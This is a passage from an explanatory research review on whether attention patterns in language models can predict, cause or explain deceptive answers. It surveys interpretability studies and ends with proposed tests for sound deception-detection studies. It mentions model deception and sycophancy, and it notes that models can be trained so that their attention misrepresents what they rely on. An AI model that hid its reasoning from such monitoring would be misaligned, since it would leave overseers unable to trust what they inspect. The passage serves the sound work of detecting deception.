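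In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention patterns of small generative models by adding a bonus to the attention scores of function words and punctuation. This raised attention to these tokens by 16–24% but didn't improve predictions in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B it helped at short distances and hurt slightly at longer ones. In Llama-3.2-3B it seemed to hurt, though only two runs support that.

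The study is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. The largest bonus raised the average weight on these tokens in OPT only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and the researchers checked the increase only over a distance of five tokens. They also argue that a model's retrieval of facts doesn't follow its attention to distant tokens. But in one of their main comparisons, at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT kept more of its attention than Llama-3.2-1B and also retrieved more facts (84.0% against 58.5%).

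### Why a large weight can mislead

An attention weight is a token's share of a head's attention, so it doesn't reflect the size of what the head copies from that token. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value is 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value is 2. The first token contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The second contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is about 22 times as much, even though it gets a ninth of the attention.

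In real models, a head can attend strongly to a token but copy little from it, because the token's vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the vector each BERT head would copy from each token at full weight. In one head, these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, although they got about as much attention. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens that got little attention in GPT-2 could have much longer value vectors than tokens that got more. In an extreme case, visual models gave extra attention to the zeros that replaced their latent thoughts.

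Kobayashi and colleagues recommend multiplying the attention weight by the length of the copied vector. This corrects for the vector's size but still doesn't measure its importance. Two long vectors can cancel out, and later layers may not use a long vector at all, as in Lopardo and colleagues' example where Wvₜ is zero.

The same measurements help explain attention sinks. For BERT's separator token, attention weight and vector length correlated at −0.69, so heads that attended to it heavily copied little from it. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing.

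Sinks can also distort measurements of other tokens. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 87% lower at 95 tokens than at 5 tokens, but at 100 tokens it was more than three times as high as at 5. Their sampling at that distance had included the first token of the text, which is a sink. They excluded the measurement, but a less obvious artefact of this kind could easily be mistaken for a finding.

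Attention patterns are also harder to interpret in later layers, where each token's representation includes information from other tokens. In the graph-search model, for example, the latent thoughts attended to identical punctuation marks that each represented a different edge.

Heads also duplicate one another. Bibal and colleagues cite evidence from BERT that heads in the same layer tend to have similar patterns. If several heads carry the same information, blocking one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information doesn't matter. A head may also take over when another stops attending, as happened in experiments on one of Anthropic's models.

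### Why did the head attend there?

Even an attention weight that accurately reflects a token's influence doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, addresses this by breaking attention scores into interpretable parts.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to express the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". An attention score multiplies the query position's residual stream by the key position's, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

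score ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (u_fᵀ M u_g)

Here a_f and b_g are the strengths of features f and g at the query and key positions, u_f and u_g are their directions, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Further terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms show which combinations of features attracted the head's attention.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", some attention heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The largest terms in their attention scores showed that these heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where these heads used it to compute attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt.

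Getting this effect required intervening on about 3–10% of heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut that number by more than half. So when the other heads aren't frozen, they compensate by attending where they otherwise wouldn't.

In the most relevant example for detecting false statements, Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together and promote "Yes", while others do so when the two clash and promote "No". Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in the heads' queries shifted the attention from the first kind of head to the second and changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the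 question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

These heads do the matching that a linear probe can't do with the same inputs. But they write the result into the residual stream, as features for plausible or discordant statements, so a probe at a later layer could probably read it.

The approach explains much more than an attention map does, but it has gaps. It breaks down the score for each position separately, while the pattern depends on the size of each score relative to the others. Many models also compute part of the score from the distance between tokens, which isn't in the residual stream. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers showed that the model attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but couldn't fully trace how that feature arose. Their examples don't include deception. An obvious next step is to check whether the heads that detect a clash also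 respond when the model writes a lie.

### Finding patterns automatically

Feature tracing requires a lot of manual work for each prompt. Katzy and colleagues instead used their image model for attention patterns to sort millions of patterns without explaining any of them. They trained it to reconstruct the hidden half of patterns from code models completing Java programs. They then grouped each head's patterns into clusters and recorded which cluster each head's pattern belonged to when the code model made a prediction.

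A classifier given only these records could judge whether a prediction was correct with 55–70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was most accurate when the model was predicting the end of a line, and only 55–60% accurate for variable names, text strings and true-or-false values. The researchers didn't compare it with a probe on activations, so the results don't show that the patterns contain anything a probe would miss.

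They also removed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, this corrected a net 271 of 2,000 predictions, 1,000 of which had been wrong. Removing a few hundred of these heads made every prediction wrong, whereas removing random heads reduced accuracy only gradually, so the classifier identifies heads that matter to the predictions.

A link between a head's attention pattern and correct predictions doesn't reveal what the head does. Removing a few heads improved accuracy whether their patterns had been linked with correct predictions or with errors. If that link reflected the heads' role, removing the ones linked with correct predictions should have lowered accuracy. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they haven't tested this.

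They describe their method as a way to find patterns and select heads for closer study, which seems right. It could help narrow a search for heads involved in deception. But it has been tested only on Java code, in inputs of exactly 256 tokens, and conversations are far less regular than code.

### Prediction, causation and explanation

Much of the disagreement about attention comes from treating three different claims as one.

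| Claim about a pattern | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| It predicts deception | It distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones in new data |
| It helps cause deception | Changing it changes how often the model deceives |
| It explains a deceptive answer | An account of what the head copied, why it attended there and how this led to the answer, confirmed by interventions |

A pattern can meet the first standard without meeting the second, as the pattern of head L26H12 in the sycophancy study might. Explanation is the most demanding standard, and the examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to meeting it. A pattern that looks reasonable isn't enough, because developers can train models so that their attention weights misrepresent what they rely on.

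Testing causation requires changing the pattern and nothing else. Bastings and Filippova cite an argument that this is impossible in a neural network, because changing attention changes other things too. Within a single head, however, researchers can separate the pattern from the values it copies. Suppose the weights and values are α and v in a deceptive run and α′ and v′ in an honest one. The difference between the head's two outputs is then

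Σⱼ α′ⱼv′ⱼ − Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ α′ⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

The first sum on the right comes from the change in the pattern, and the second from the change in the values. Patching the head's output, as in *The Point of No Return*, changes both. To test the pattern alone, researchers would insert the attention weights from the honest run into the deceptive run and keep the deceptive run's values. The resulting changes in later layers would be part of the effect they are measuring.

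### Tests for a sound study

A study claiming that attention patterns reveal deception should include the following tests.

- Honest and deceptive answers should come from the same prompt, sampled many times. If the prompts have to differ, they should have the same length and put corresponding information in the same positions. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the prompt.
- A baseline classifier should receive only the length of the text and the position of each measured token. Attention depends on both, so any claim about deception should rest on what the patterns add to this baseline. Researchers should also report results with and without attention sinks.
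- Researchers should shuffle the weights within each row of the pattern and retrain the classifier. Shuffling preserves attention entropy but removes the information about which tokens the head attended to. If the classifier does just as well, the location of the attention didn't matter.
- A well-tuned probe should get the same training examples and cover as many tokens and layers as the attention features, unlike the activation classifier in *The Point of No Return*. A combined classifier should then show whether attention adds anything to the probe.
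- Researchers should change the pattern while holding the values fixed, then count how many new answers are deceptive. As a control, they should insert patterns from other deceptive answers to the same prompt, since any unfamiliar pattern might disrupt the model. They should also change several heads together in case one compensates for another.
- The final test should use kinds of deception that were absent from training. A classifier trained on outright lies should also face omissions and misleading truths, along with honest answers to difficult questions, which it shouldn't flag.
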